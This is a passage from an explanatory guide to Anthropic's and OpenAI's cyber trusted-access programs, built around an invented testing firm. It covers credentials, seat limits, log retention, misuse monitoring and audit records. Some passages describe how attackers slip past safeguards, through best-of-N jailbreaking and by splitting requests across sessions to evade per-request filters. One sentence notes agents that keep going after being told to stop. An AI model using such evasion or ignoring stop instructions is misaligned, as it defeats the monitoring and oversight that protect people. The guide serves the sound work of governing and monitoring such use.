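
OpenAI does not appear to have published the partner program's contract. The clearest public condition is that only the partner, not the customer, gets access to the underlying models. OpenAI also writes that safeguards "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. That wording does not show which safeguards a particular partner must have. Anthropic's help page at least states what a client may receive.

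The invented firm would therefore need to ask OpenAI whether the bank may receive exploit code, whether each new client needs approval, and whether admission as a partner counts as the written consent that the Daybreak addendum requires for sharing capabilities. Its contract with the bank should also specify which systems it may test and who can authorize advanced actions. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, advises providers to include these terms in their contracts and in the written procedures their staff follow.

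### Duties over accounts and keys

OpenAI's addendum ties access to "Approved Access Credentials", which are the customer's organization ID, its API keys and the user IDs that OpenAI has approved. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify its account. Anyone who copies the key can usually send requests as that account.

The participant has four duties over these credentials:

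- It may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it.
- It may not share the credentials with third parties, or share or sell the capabilities without OpenAI's prior written consent.
- It is responsible for everything done with the credentials.
- It must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorized use.

The wording does not make clear whether written consent could also permit sharing the credentials themselves. It is safer to assume that it could not, and a partner has little reason to give its credentials to a client.

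Responsibility for "all activities" matters most when someone steals a key. Suppose a tester accidentally uploads a script containing a key to a public code repository, and a stranger uses the key to attack a hospital. The addendum has no exception for theft, and the firm's duty to cover OpenAI's costs applies to "any use" of the credentials that violates the addendum. On a literal reading, the firm would have to pay OpenAI's costs from the attack.

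OpenAI does not define "immediately" in hours, and reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The firm should report the exposed key when it finds the upload, without waiting to learn whether anyone used it. It should also cancel the key at once.

In its September approval notice, Anthropic warned the participant that access would not carry over to a personal workspace or a new organization. The current help page has the same rule and treats a company's Claude and Claude Console accounts as separate organizations. For Red Team and Specialized Access, administrators may add only members of the team named in the application who meet the tier's security requirements. A freelance tester on a personal laptop would therefore not qualify for the firm's Red Team workspace. Outside workers also pose a practical risk, since people without approval reportedly reached a Mythos model through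 a contractor in April 2026.

On most business accounts, an administrator or owner must turn on access after approval. An Anthropic administrator assigns the program to a workspace or a custom role. At OpenAI, an owner enables Daybreak for chosen users or for a chosen API project, and must set up user and API access separately. Anthropic recommends treating each approval like any other privileged access and keeping each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. At the firm, testers would get Red Team Access, other security staff would get Defense Access, and the accounts department would get neither.

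### Required security controls

Both companies require more than a password. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An attacker can capture that code with a fake login page and use it immediately. Phishing-resistant MFA, which usually relies on a passkey or a physical key, prevents this by tying the login to the real site's address. Single sign-on (SSO) lets staff reach many services through one company login.

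| Access | Sign-in | API keys | People, devices and networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVP Defense Access | MFA; phishing-resistant MFA from 15 December 2026 | Replaced at least every seven days; no static or long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | None listed |
| CVP Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant MFA | Replaced at least every seven days, but turned off in the Console | Company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
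| CVP Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant MFA and SSO | Same as Red Team Access | Same as Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Advanced Account Security with a physical key | None listed | Eligible paid plan |
| Daybreak Blue, organizations | No specific method in the onboarding guide | From an enabled internal project | Approved internal users |
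| Daybreak Red | Enforced SSO | From an enabled internal project | Approved internal users; an IP allowlist by default for GPT-6 Cyber through the API |

Anthropic's rules on API keys for the two higher tiers don't quite match. Applicants attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but Anthropic's Console setup instructions require keys to be turned off. The attestation may cover keys that the organization uses elsewhere, but Anthropic does not explain. The firm should plan on having no keys in its Red Team workspace. The Console enforces this setting by keeping a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements, but for background checks Anthropic appears to rely on the firm's attestation.

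The change on 15 December affects Defense Access. Suppose the firm runs a nightly program that sends its own code to Claude for review, using a key that it replaces every Monday. This meets the current rule but will stop working under the new one. Anthropic recommends moving to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the company's own systems and receives a short-lived pass, so there is no lasting key to steal. A thief can do a lot with a key that lasts a week, given that the Hacktron researchers needed less than 72 hours to break into OpenAI.

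OpenAI sets its most detailed sign-in rules for individuals. They must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords, as well as codes sent by email or text message. They must also register at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for secure sign-in. OpenAI first announced that it would require physical keys from 1 September 2026, but its help pages later listed a deadline of 1 October for existing users.

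A passkey stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not count as the physical key. According to OpenAI, the key needs current FIDO2 certification, must prevent its secret from being copied off the device, and must let OpenAI verify its model when the user registers it. The TrustKey T110 and T120 are currently ineligible. An individual whose setup lapses can lose approval. Losing every sign-in method and recovery key can mean losing the account, so it is sensible to buy a second physical key, although OpenAI requires only one.

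The invented firm follows the organizational rules instead. For Daybreak Red, it must enforce SSO in every organization or workspace where it uses the tier. According to OpenAI's setup guide, a company sets its MFA and device rules in its own login system, and those rules apply only when people sign in through that system. If SSO were optional, a tester could avoid the rules by signing in with a separate password.

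GPT-6 Cyber adds an IP allowlist, a list of network addresses from which OpenAI will accept API requests. The allowlist would block a thief who copied a key and used it from home, but it might not stop an intruder already inside the firm's network. It would also block testers at the bank's offices unless they sent their requests through the firm's network. OpenAI describes the allowlist as the default, which suggests that it makes exceptions, but it has published no criteria for them.

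### Counting seats

Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, and Anthropic counts every organization administrator as a seat, according to the Console instructions. The invented firm has 70 testers and six administrators, for a total of 76, which is one over the limit.

If a 76th person puts the organization over its limit, every workspace loses CVP access until the organization is back within it. All 70 testers would then lose the loosened safeguards, possibly halfway through the bank's test. The firm can bring the number down in several ways.

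| Change | Testers | Administrators | Seats used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 6 | 76 | Every workspace loses access |
| Remove one tester from the workspace | 69 | 6 | 75 | Within the limit, with no seat free |
| Remove one person's administrator role | 70 | 5 | 75 | Within the limit, with no seat free |
| Remove three people's administrator roles | 70 | 3 | 73 | Within the limit, with two seats free |

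Removing three administrator roles is the best of these options. It lets every tester keep working, leaves room for two new hires, and reduces the number of accounts that could change the firm's security settings. The three people must also stay out of the Red Team workspace, because they would still take up seats as members. An administrator can then check the count in the Console. Anthropic implies that access returns without a new application but does not specify how quickly.

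The firm could also move testers who only triage findings into a Defense Access workspace, because that tier has no default user limit. Those testers would presumably stop counting toward the 75. Opening a second Claude organization would be a poor way around the limit, since it would need its own application and Anthropic might see it as evasion.

An organization with exactly 75 seats in use can cause the same outage with an ordinary staff change. If a tester leaves and the firm adds the replacement before removing the old account, the total reaches 76. Making an office manager an administrator also brings the total to 76. The firm should remove old accounts before adding new ones, and keep a seat or two free while a client's test is running.

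The rule is tighter still in Specialized Access, which allows 25 users, so six administrators would leave room for only 19 testers. Anthropic says that administrators count toward the limit in the Console but does not say whether owners do on a Claude Enterprise plan, so a firm on that plan should ask. OpenAI has published no comparable limit for Daybreak.

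## What is logged, how long it is kept and who reads it

When the invented firm's agent explores the regional bank's network, much of what it finds passes through the developer's computers. The agent's software sends the contents of each file the model needs to read as part of the next request. A stored log of a penetration test can therefore include the bank's configuration files, working passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws.

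Anthropic requires most CVP participants to let it store this material for at least 30 days. OpenAI also keeps logs by default, but approved customers can avoid this. Both companies want to examine many requests together because a filter that checks only one at a time misses some attacks.

### Why one request is not enough

A filter can stop a plain request for malware as it arrives, but it does worse against someone who spreads the work across sessions and accounts. A thief targeting the bank's remote-login server might ask in one session how the product checks passwords, in another why a certain input crashes it, and in a third, from a different account, how to take control of a program after a crash. A student could ask any of these questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives a similar example, in which each request looks like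 ordinary research but together they suggest an attempted cyberattack.

The main technical example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets the model to ignore its safeguards. Because a single failed attempt may look like an oddly worded question, the attack is easier to recognize from a few hundred attempts in a row. Anthropic adds that espionage and data extortion campaigns only become visible across many requests.

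Stored logs can also protect a participant. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that the company finds such theft difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. If a thief used a participant's credentials, the change from the participant's usual work might be the first warning. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that some risks from agents develop during a long task, for instance when an agent continues after someone has told it to stop.

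The reasoning is sound, but neither announcement gives figures for how much misuse stored logs have helped detect, so an outsider can't tell whether keeping logs for 30 days helps detect much more misuse than keeping them for seven.

### One request from submission to deletion

On 1 December, one of the firm's testers asks Claude Mythos 5.2 for an exploit that works on the bank's staging server. The firm uses the Claude Console with data retention on. The request goes through up to five stages:

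1. **Live filtering.** Anthropic's filters examine the request as it arrives and may block it. CVP approval leaves the filters for other fields, such as biology, in place.
2. **Storage.** Anthropic stores the prompt and the model's output.
3. **Automated review.** Safety systems analyze the stored data, including patterns across requests, and flag content that looks harmful.
4. **Human review.** If the systems flag the exchange, one of a small set of approved reviewers may read it.
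5. **Deletion.** Anthropic's systems delete the exchange automatically after 30 days, on about 31 December, unless an exception applies.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations. Reviewers must use a controlled access path, and the system records every access in a tamper-proof log that they cannot suppress. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of grounds for access, so there may be others. Most customers cannot check the access log themselves, but eligible organizations can add audit logs that show when someone has looked at their data, and can encrypt the data with keys they manage.

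Two Anthropic documents describe the exceptions to deletion differently. Under its retention guide, Anthropic keeps data past 30 days in the "rare cases" where its systems have flagged the data or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a period of "at least 30 days", with exceptions for a safety investigation or a legal duty. Data flagged by mistake and never investigated would be kept longer under the retention guide, but perhaps not under *Covered Models*.

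Neither page limits how long flagged material may be kept. Under its general retention rules as of November 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs that violated the Usage Policy for up to two years, and its safety classifier scores for up to seven. If those periods still apply, a penetration test wrongly flagged as a violation could leave the bank's data in storage long after the firm has delivered its report.

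Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In OpenAI's lawsuit with The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), its obligations under that order ended on 26 September 2025, but the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September of that year.

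### Covered Models

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company designated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as Covered Models. Fable is the generally available counterpart of Mythos, with the same underlying model but extra safeguards, particularly for security and biology. Anthropic added version 5.1 of both on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November. The Opus and Sonnet models are not Covered Models.

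The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their prompts and outputs. It affected organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), even if Anthropic had promised it in a contract. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer using a Covered Model agrees that Anthropic may retain and review inputs, outputs and other data about that use. The clause "supersedes any modified retention commitments", with ZDR given as an example. ZDR settings still apply to older models.

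Read literally, the clause would also override the ZDR that Anthropic has since granted some customers on Covered Models. These customers should check that their written terms expressly prevail over the clause.

An organization with ZDR must turn on retention before it can use these models under the standard rule. How it does this and where the data is stored depend on how the organization buys access.

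| Route to Claude | Where the customer turns retention on | Where the stored data stays |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Each workspace | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Each workspace | With Anthropic, under the same controls |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer's AWS settings | In Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | The customer's Google Cloud settings | In Google's cloud |
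| Microsoft Foundry | A separate Azure subscription, if the existing one has ZDR | Not specified |

The location of the data does not determine who can read it. Anthropic's terms normally give it no access to what customers do on Bedrock or Google's platform, but they make an exception for Covered Models. Anthropic may process data from the use of those models on the customer's behalf, under its data processing agreement with the customer.

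### The CVP's own rule

The CVP has a separate retention requirement that applies to all participants and every model they use through the program. It therefore applies to exploit work done with Claude Opus 5.5, even though Opus is not a Covered Model. Anthropic says the purpose is to monitor and reduce cyber misuse.

The one exemption is for organizations that Anthropic has excused from retention on Fable or Mythos. They can use all the CVP's models with ZDR, but only internally. The exemption would not cover the firm's work for the bank, which is external use.

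The CVP requires human review of automated flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet support that review. Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers who have an exemption from retention. A firm without an exemption cannot use the CVP on Bedrock, even if it is willing to have everything stored. Anthropic is working on wider access and tells customers to ask their account team about an exemption in the meantime.

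### What changed after customers objected

The June rule was awkward for businesses that had promised their clients strict confidentiality. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the new models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. It attributes this partly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR allows such data retention only if a company justifies it and controls who processes the data.

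On 1 September, Anthropic changed course and offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, later adding Fable 5.2. Willing's headline overstates the offer, because retention remained the default for everyone else. The option covers a customer's own internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Live filters and the Usage Policy still apply, so some monitoring continues even though ZDR removes the stored record.

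Anthropic intends the option as a bridge to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. Under EFS, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build offensive cyber tools or the use of stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

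Customers can choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data. The customer also needs people to handle the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff".

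Sending flags to the customer works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key, but not when it is the customer. Anthropic's announcement does not cover what happens if a customer ignores a flag, or whether Anthropic would find out. This is a serious gap for a program that loosens safeguards for penetration testers, and Anthropic will presumably have to close it before it lets many CVP participants rely on EFS.

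EFS is not yet generally available. Anthropic planned to begin a phased rollout in the fall and make EFS broadly available by the end of the season. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes the rollout to eligible customers as under way and warns that filling in the form does not guarantee access. But on 2 December the company's CVP help page still described what participants could do "once" EFS was available. Some customers may have it already, but the invented firm should not plan a test around it.

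### OpenAI's logs and Private Safety Processing

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm. Eligible customers can apply for Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring, either of which can keep their content out of these logs.

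Approval for Daybreak does not include ZDR. OpenAI's June help page called the two "separate", and the current overview states that Daybreak does not grant ZDR by default. A participant that wants both must apply for each. OpenAI's public pages do not make retention a condition of the program, as Anthropic's rule does, so a participant can have both.

GPT-6 Cyber comes with an extra condition. If a project uses ZDR, OpenAI requires the customer to set up Private Safety Processing before the model will work there. OpenAI previewed this system on 19 August, in a post that criticized unnamed rivals for making customers accept storage of sensitive content. Its existing safeguards for ZDR customers judge each interaction separately, and the new system looks for patterns across related ones. As OpenAI describes it, the process works as follows:

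1. The customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they detect a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account.
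5. The customer can investigate with its own records. To appeal or explain, it can choose to share relevant content with OpenAI.

OpenAI's employees do not see the content, even after it is flagged. The only stated exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

An automated system has to read unencrypted text to judge it, but OpenAI's announcement did not explain where the text is decrypted or what would stop an employee from intercepting it there. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, when it planned to begin the rollout. The condition for GPT-6 Cyber suggests that at least some customers now have the system.

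Private Safety Processing and EFS both leave the content with the customer. They differ mainly in that, under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns that something has gone wrong and can act on it. A dishonest firm therefore could not simply delete the alert, but OpenAI could also take action against an honest firm without having read what it did. The Next Web notes that Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. This excludes many independent researchers.

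### The dispute over Daybreak Blue sessions

In the autumn, individual researchers on personal accounts were worried about training instead. Daybreak Blue requires them to use Advanced Account Security, which automatically switches off the "improve the model for everyone" setting. Until the autumn, this had kept their sessions out of OpenAI's training data.

In late October, OpenAI emailed participants to say that from 29 November it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts even with that setting off. Johnson quotes the stated purpose as "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse". According to *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026), the change did not affect business and enterprise accounts, ordinary ChatGPT use or the handling of ZDR.

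Security researchers objected on LinkedIn and X. Their sessions often contain details of unpublished, unpatched flaws, some from clients' projects, and a researcher bound by confidentiality can't put such material into a training set. Johnson reports that researchers also feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with their businesses. Mathematicians were already asking whether OpenAI had benefited in the same way from their work with its models.

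According to Cornelißen, citing the news site Runtime Wire, OpenAI responded with a second email promising a separate way to exclude Daybreak sessions from training, with details to follow shortly before 29 November. OpenAI could still use interactions for safety purposes if a safety review flagged them. On 5 November, Johnson reported that Fouad Matin, safety lead at OpenAI, said in a clarification that participants could continue to opt out and that the data would be used to prevent abuse, not to train on defenders' work.

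The clarification is narrower than the notice. "Improve our models" could cover almost any training, and the word "including" makes safeguards only one of its purposes. Even the narrower purpose puts confidentiality at risk, since training a filter to recognize dangerous exploits may require using real ones. Cornelißen also points out that researchers must now find and switch on a protection they previously had by default.

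The change does not apply to the invented firm's organizational account. By default, OpenAI does not train on business, enterprise or API data, and Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. The danger is that a tester with personal Blue access will use it for the bank's work. The firm should forbid that, and anyone with such an account should confirm that the opt-out is on.

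### How much a flag proves

Automated review can produce many false alarms even when it is fairly accurate, because abusers are rare. If a program has 1,000 accounts, five of which belong to abusers, and the system flags 90 percent of abusers and 2 percent of honest users, it will flag about 20 honest users and four or five abusers. These numbers are invented because neither company has published its own.

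On average, the system flags 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 abusers and 0.02 × 995 = 19.9 honest users, or about 24 accounts in total. The chance that a flagged account belongs to an abuser is therefore

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 19.9) ≈ 18 percent.

More than four in five flagged accounts are honest, so a flag alone is weak grounds for suspension. This share depends heavily on how often the system flags honest users.

| Honest users flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Abusers flagged | Flagged accounts that are abusers |
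|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 2% | 19.9 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 10% | 99.5 | 4.5 | 4% |

Penetration testers probably belong toward the bottom of the table, because the log may not show that the client gave permission. A developer can adjust its system for approved testers, but it then risks missing an abuser who has gained approval.

Human review would raise the share of correct decisions from 18 to 80 percent if reviewers correctly identified 90 percent of the flagged abusers and wrongly condemned 5 percent of the flagged honest users. They would then act against about four abusers and one honest account. This assumes that the reviewers don't repeat the system's mistakes, which they might if they see the same log and know nothing about the bank's letter. Asking the firm would often settle the matter faster than rereading the log.

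The strongest argument for letting a developer's staff read flagged content is that they can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, which Anthropic accepts is valuable. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can't review flagged content this way unless the customer shares the evidence, so an honest participant needs its own records to clear itself.

### Confidentiality against detection

Stored logs could expose the bank to attack as well as embarrassment. Thirty days of a testing firm's logs could describe unpatched flaws at several clients, and the developer's archive holds logs from many such firms. An intruder who reached the archive would learn which organizations to attack and how. Limiting who can review the logs and keeping tamper-proof records of access reduce the danger from employees, but do much less against someone who steals the archive.

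However, people given loosened safeguards could do the most damage through misuse, and the live filters let through much of what they ask for. Reviewing a period of past use is therefore more valuable in a trusted access program than elsewhere. A general exemption for penetration testers would remove the records of the accounts a thief would most like to control. A better compromise is for the customer to keep the data while the developer runs the detection, provided the developer also learns of serious flags. OpenAI's design, as described, meets that condition.

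A client cannot rely on the label "zero data retention" alone either. Willing advises buyers to ask whether the provider keeps metadata, telemetry and safety signals, who controls the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers. The bank could ask the testing firm the same questions.

At present the firm has five ways to handle the bank's data.

| Arrangement | Available for the bank's test? | Who stores the content | Who can read it after a flag |
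|---|---|---|---|
| CVP Red Team Access with retention | Yes, as an approved managed service | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| CVP with a ZDR exemption | No, internal use only | Nobody | Nobody |
| CVP with EFS | Not yet, and Anthropic has not specified whether it will cover managed services | The firm, in its own cloud account | The firm's staff |
| Daybreak Red with ordinary logs | Only through the partner program | OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI staff |
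| Daybreak Red with ZDR | Only through the partner program, with separate ZDR approval | Nobody, or the firm if it uses Private Safety Processing | The firm's staff, if it stores the content; OpenAI sees a limited signal |

If the bank accepts storage, the CVP with retention is the simplest choice. The firm should tell the bank in the contract that the developer keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, that the developer's reviewers may read flagged material, and that the developer may keep such material much longer. If the bank refuses, the firm should ask OpenAI whether partners can use ZDR for client work, since the public pages don't cover this. A bank with its own red team could also seek a ZDR exemption and run the most sensitive tests itself, because testing its own systems is internal use.

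Whichever arrangement it chooses, the firm can make the logs less useful to a thief. It can ask the bank to create test accounts and cancel them when the test ends. It can also keep the agent away from databases of customer records and urge the bank to fix the worst flaws before the 30 days are up. Hiding the bank's identity is harder because the agent needs the real network addresses to stay within scope, and those addresses will be in the log.

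## What developers may check and what records to keep

A log can show that a tester asked for an exploit, but not that the regional bank agreed to the test. To learn that, a developer has to rely on what the hypothetical firm tells it and on any right to check. The developer could check in five ways.

| Way of checking | How it works | In OpenAI's published terms | In Anthropic's published terms |
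|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The participant promises in the contract that a fact is true and answers for it if it is false | Yes | None in the help pages, but the program terms are not public |
| Attestation | The participant formally states that a fact is true or a control is in place | Yes | Yes |
| Request for documents | The developer asks for proof | Yes, before and after approval | Yes, before and after approval |
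| Inspection | The developer's staff examine the participant's premises or systems | No express right | No express right |
| Outside audit | An independent party examines the participant and reports | No | Not required, though an existing audit can support an application |

Warranties and attestations produce no evidence themselves. Their main effect is to settle who is at fault if the truth comes out later.

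### OpenAI's warranty and the duty to update answers

Under OpenAI's addendum, the customer warrants that its application answers are "true and correct in all respects". The person submitting the form makes a weaker attestation, that the answers are accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiries. They also attest that they have authority to sign and all necessary internal approvals.

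Suppose a firm warrants that every tester is an employee, and its security manager attests to this based on a staff list that wrongly includes a contractor. The manager may have attested honestly, but the firm has still breached its warranty.

The addendum also states the duty to update answers twice, and the second version is stricter. The first requires notice of "material changes". The second makes it a material breach to fail to notify OpenAI in writing that information has changed or is no longer complete. Under the stricter wording, even a new main contact requires notice, since the form asks who that is. The firm should report every change to an answer, however small.

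The addendum sets no deadline, but the person who signs it promises to write promptly after discovering an error. If that person leaves, someone else at the firm needs to take this over. Notices under the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement must go to OpenAI's legal department, so a message to an account manager might not count.

### How far OpenAI can demand proof

According to its onboarding guide, OpenAI first verifies the business through Persona, an identity-checking company, and then checks eligibility itself. Applicants must also be willing to supply more information after they gain access.

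The addendum lets OpenAI require "additional documentation or assurances" before allowing continued use whenever it decides, at its sole discretion, that they are necessary. The clause doesn't list the documents, set a deadline or exempt a client's confidential material, so OpenAI could ask for the bank's authorization letter or for proof that a tester works for the firm.

The addendum gives OpenAI no express right to inspect a firm's premises or systems. But OpenAI may make access conditional on additional requirements, which could presumably include an inspection. The firm could refuse and lose its access. An inspection right would let OpenAI insist on seeing the firm's systems even if the firm would rather leave the program.

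The May 2025 Services Agreement does not add a right for OpenAI to inspect customers. Its audit clause instead lets a customer request independent auditors' reports on OpenAI's own security once a year. The version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, has the same clause. The current standard edition is dated 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. A participant should check that edition, or its own negotiated agreement, before assuming that OpenAI cannot inspect the participant.

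The firm's client work would also fall under OpenAI's partner program. The program's public page, *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, gives no audit or record-keeping terms. If OpenAI has the right to inspect testing firms, the unpublished partner contract is a likely place to find it.

### Anthropic's evidence and attestations

Anthropic asks for more proof when someone applies. On its help page, it tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. If the invented firm relies on a testing accreditation, it should link to the accrediting body's entry for the firm.

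An in-house red team must also prove that its organization has a security program. Anthropic accepts a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of which involve an outside assessment of the organization's security controls. An audit is optional, because Anthropic also accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. Even a general security audit would not normally show whether testers had kept their use of Claude within scope.

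Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that each test is authorized in advance. This confirmation is likewise only a promise about future tests, and the help page includes no request for the authorizations themselves.

Anthropic requires organizations in every CVP tier to attest to their security controls. For the two higher tiers, these include background checks. Anthropic does not define the term, so a firm that made one brief database search could attest to having done them. OpenAI's rules for subcontractors, *Professional Services Security Measures*, are more specific. Subcontractors must verify a worker's identity to a named US government standard, check employment and education where the law allows, and search criminal records everywhere the person lived or worked in the previous seven years, or for the longest period the law permits.

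After approval, Anthropic can request information under its ordinary contract, the *Commercial Terms*, which obliges customers to cooperate with reasonable requests that support compliance with the Usage Policy. The corresponding clause in the *K12 Terms*, Anthropic's contract for schools, covers verifying a customer's "identity and use of the Services". This duty to provide information is narrower than a duty to admit inspectors and, unlike OpenAI's clause, is limited to reasonable requests. The CVP terms and the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum are not public, and either could go further.

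Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not say on its help page that participants must update their answers, and they cannot edit an application after submitting it. But Anthropic's approval covers the uses described in the application, so the firm should still write to Anthropic when its work changes and keep the reply.

Clients should not mistake program approval for an audit. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, the security vendor Secure.com calls Anthropic's vetting "an independent read on how we operate". Whether Secure.com joined the older single-level program or the current one, it did so by application. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it visits applicants or examines their past tests.

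### The US government's part in Specialized Access

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems. Anthropic sets no target time for these reviews.

The help page does not name the agency or state what Anthropic shares with it or whether it can veto an applicant. Officials might know things Anthropic cannot easily learn, such as whether a company really operates part of a power grid. They help screen applicants, but there is no public sign that they monitor participants afterwards.

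If the invented firm sought Specialized Access for the bank's connection to a clearing network, its application might describe how the bank moves money, and a US agency might read the application. A bank outside the United States could object, so the firm should get the bank's consent before including any details that identify the bank.

### What a real audit clause would cost

OpenAI's data processing addendum, which covers personal data, offers a model for stronger terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts* reproduces an older version that gives customers a right to audit OpenAI. Where the law requires it, OpenAI must cooperate with audits needed to confirm that it is handling the customer's data as agreed. The customer must give reasonable notice, sign a confidentiality agreement, pay the whole cost and minimize disruption. Where the law permits, OpenAI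 may provide a summary of an outside audit instead. The results are OpenAI's confidential information.

OpenAI could send someone to compare a sample of a security firm's test records with its clients' authorization letters. That would be much better evidence than an attestation, but the inspector would see the weaknesses of every client in the sample. The firm would need those clients' permission, and some would refuse.

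Inspecting every approved organization would also take many inspectors. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* puts the number of these organizations at 2,000. If two inspectors spent five working days on each one, and each inspector worked 220 days a year, inspecting them all in one year would take about 91 inspectors. These working times are invented, but they show how much the cost depends on which organizations OpenAI inspects.

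| Whom OpenAI inspects each year | Organizations | Inspector-days | Full-time inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 20,000 | 91 |
| A random 5 percent | 100 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Only those flagged, at about 24 per 1,000 | 49 | 490 | 2.2 |

The flag rate comes from the earlier illustration of automated review. Random inspection is affordable, but a dishonest firm would have only about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of being inspected in three years. Inspecting flagged organizations costs less and would clear many honest ones, but it misses any abuser the automated systems fail to flag. A sensible program would combine the two, which would take about seven inspectors. An outside auditor could do the inspections and report only whether the records matched, so that the developer wouldn't learn about clients' weaknesses.

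### The evidence file for the bank's test

Neither company's public terms require participants to keep a file on each test. But the terms do set conditions, and the firm needs records to prove it met them if a developer asks. The table separates what the terms require from what is prudent.

| Item | What to keep | Required by the terms | Prudent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed authorization | A letter from a bank officer with authority over the systems, plus any permission needed from a supplier | The owner's permission | Having it in writing |
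| Scope and dates | Network addresses, permitted methods, start and end times, exclusions and approved changes | Staying within the authorization | Keeping every dated version |
| Approved users | Each person's name, account and tier, with the dates access began and ended | OpenAI: own personnel with a valid need. Anthropic: members of the named team | Keeping a dated list |
| Program papers | Applications, accepted terms, approval notices and proof of attested controls | True statements; for OpenAI, written notice of changes | Keeping copies and proof |
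| Agent instructions | The exact text given to each agent, the model used and the network settings | No record required | The whole item |
| Run logs | Prompts, outputs, commands, request IDs, times and blocked connections | No record required | The whole item |
| Disposal of findings | Who received each finding, and when the firm deleted exploits, passwords and copied data | No published deletion rule | The whole item |

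OpenAI's onboarding guide also tells teams to name the person who will run the first workflow and the person who will review it. The firm should name both people for every test, because a log entry under a shared team name does not show who made a decision.

Suppose Anthropic writes in January to ask about the exploit that a tester requested for the bank's staging server on 1 December. The firm finds the bank's letter, which permits exploitation of that server from 1 to 12 December. The user list shows that the tester belonged to the approved team, and the run log contains the request. The firm's network control records show that the agent connected only to the staging server. Together these records make a good case that the work was authorized and stayed in scope, while the letter alone would show only that it was authorized.

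Anthropic may have deleted its own copy of the exchange by then, so the firm's log could be the only one left. Anthropic might wonder whether anyone had altered it. The firm can reduce that doubt by computing a hash of the log each evening and emailing the hash to the bank. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and any later edit to the log would produce a different one. The hash doesn't prove that the log was complete in the first place.

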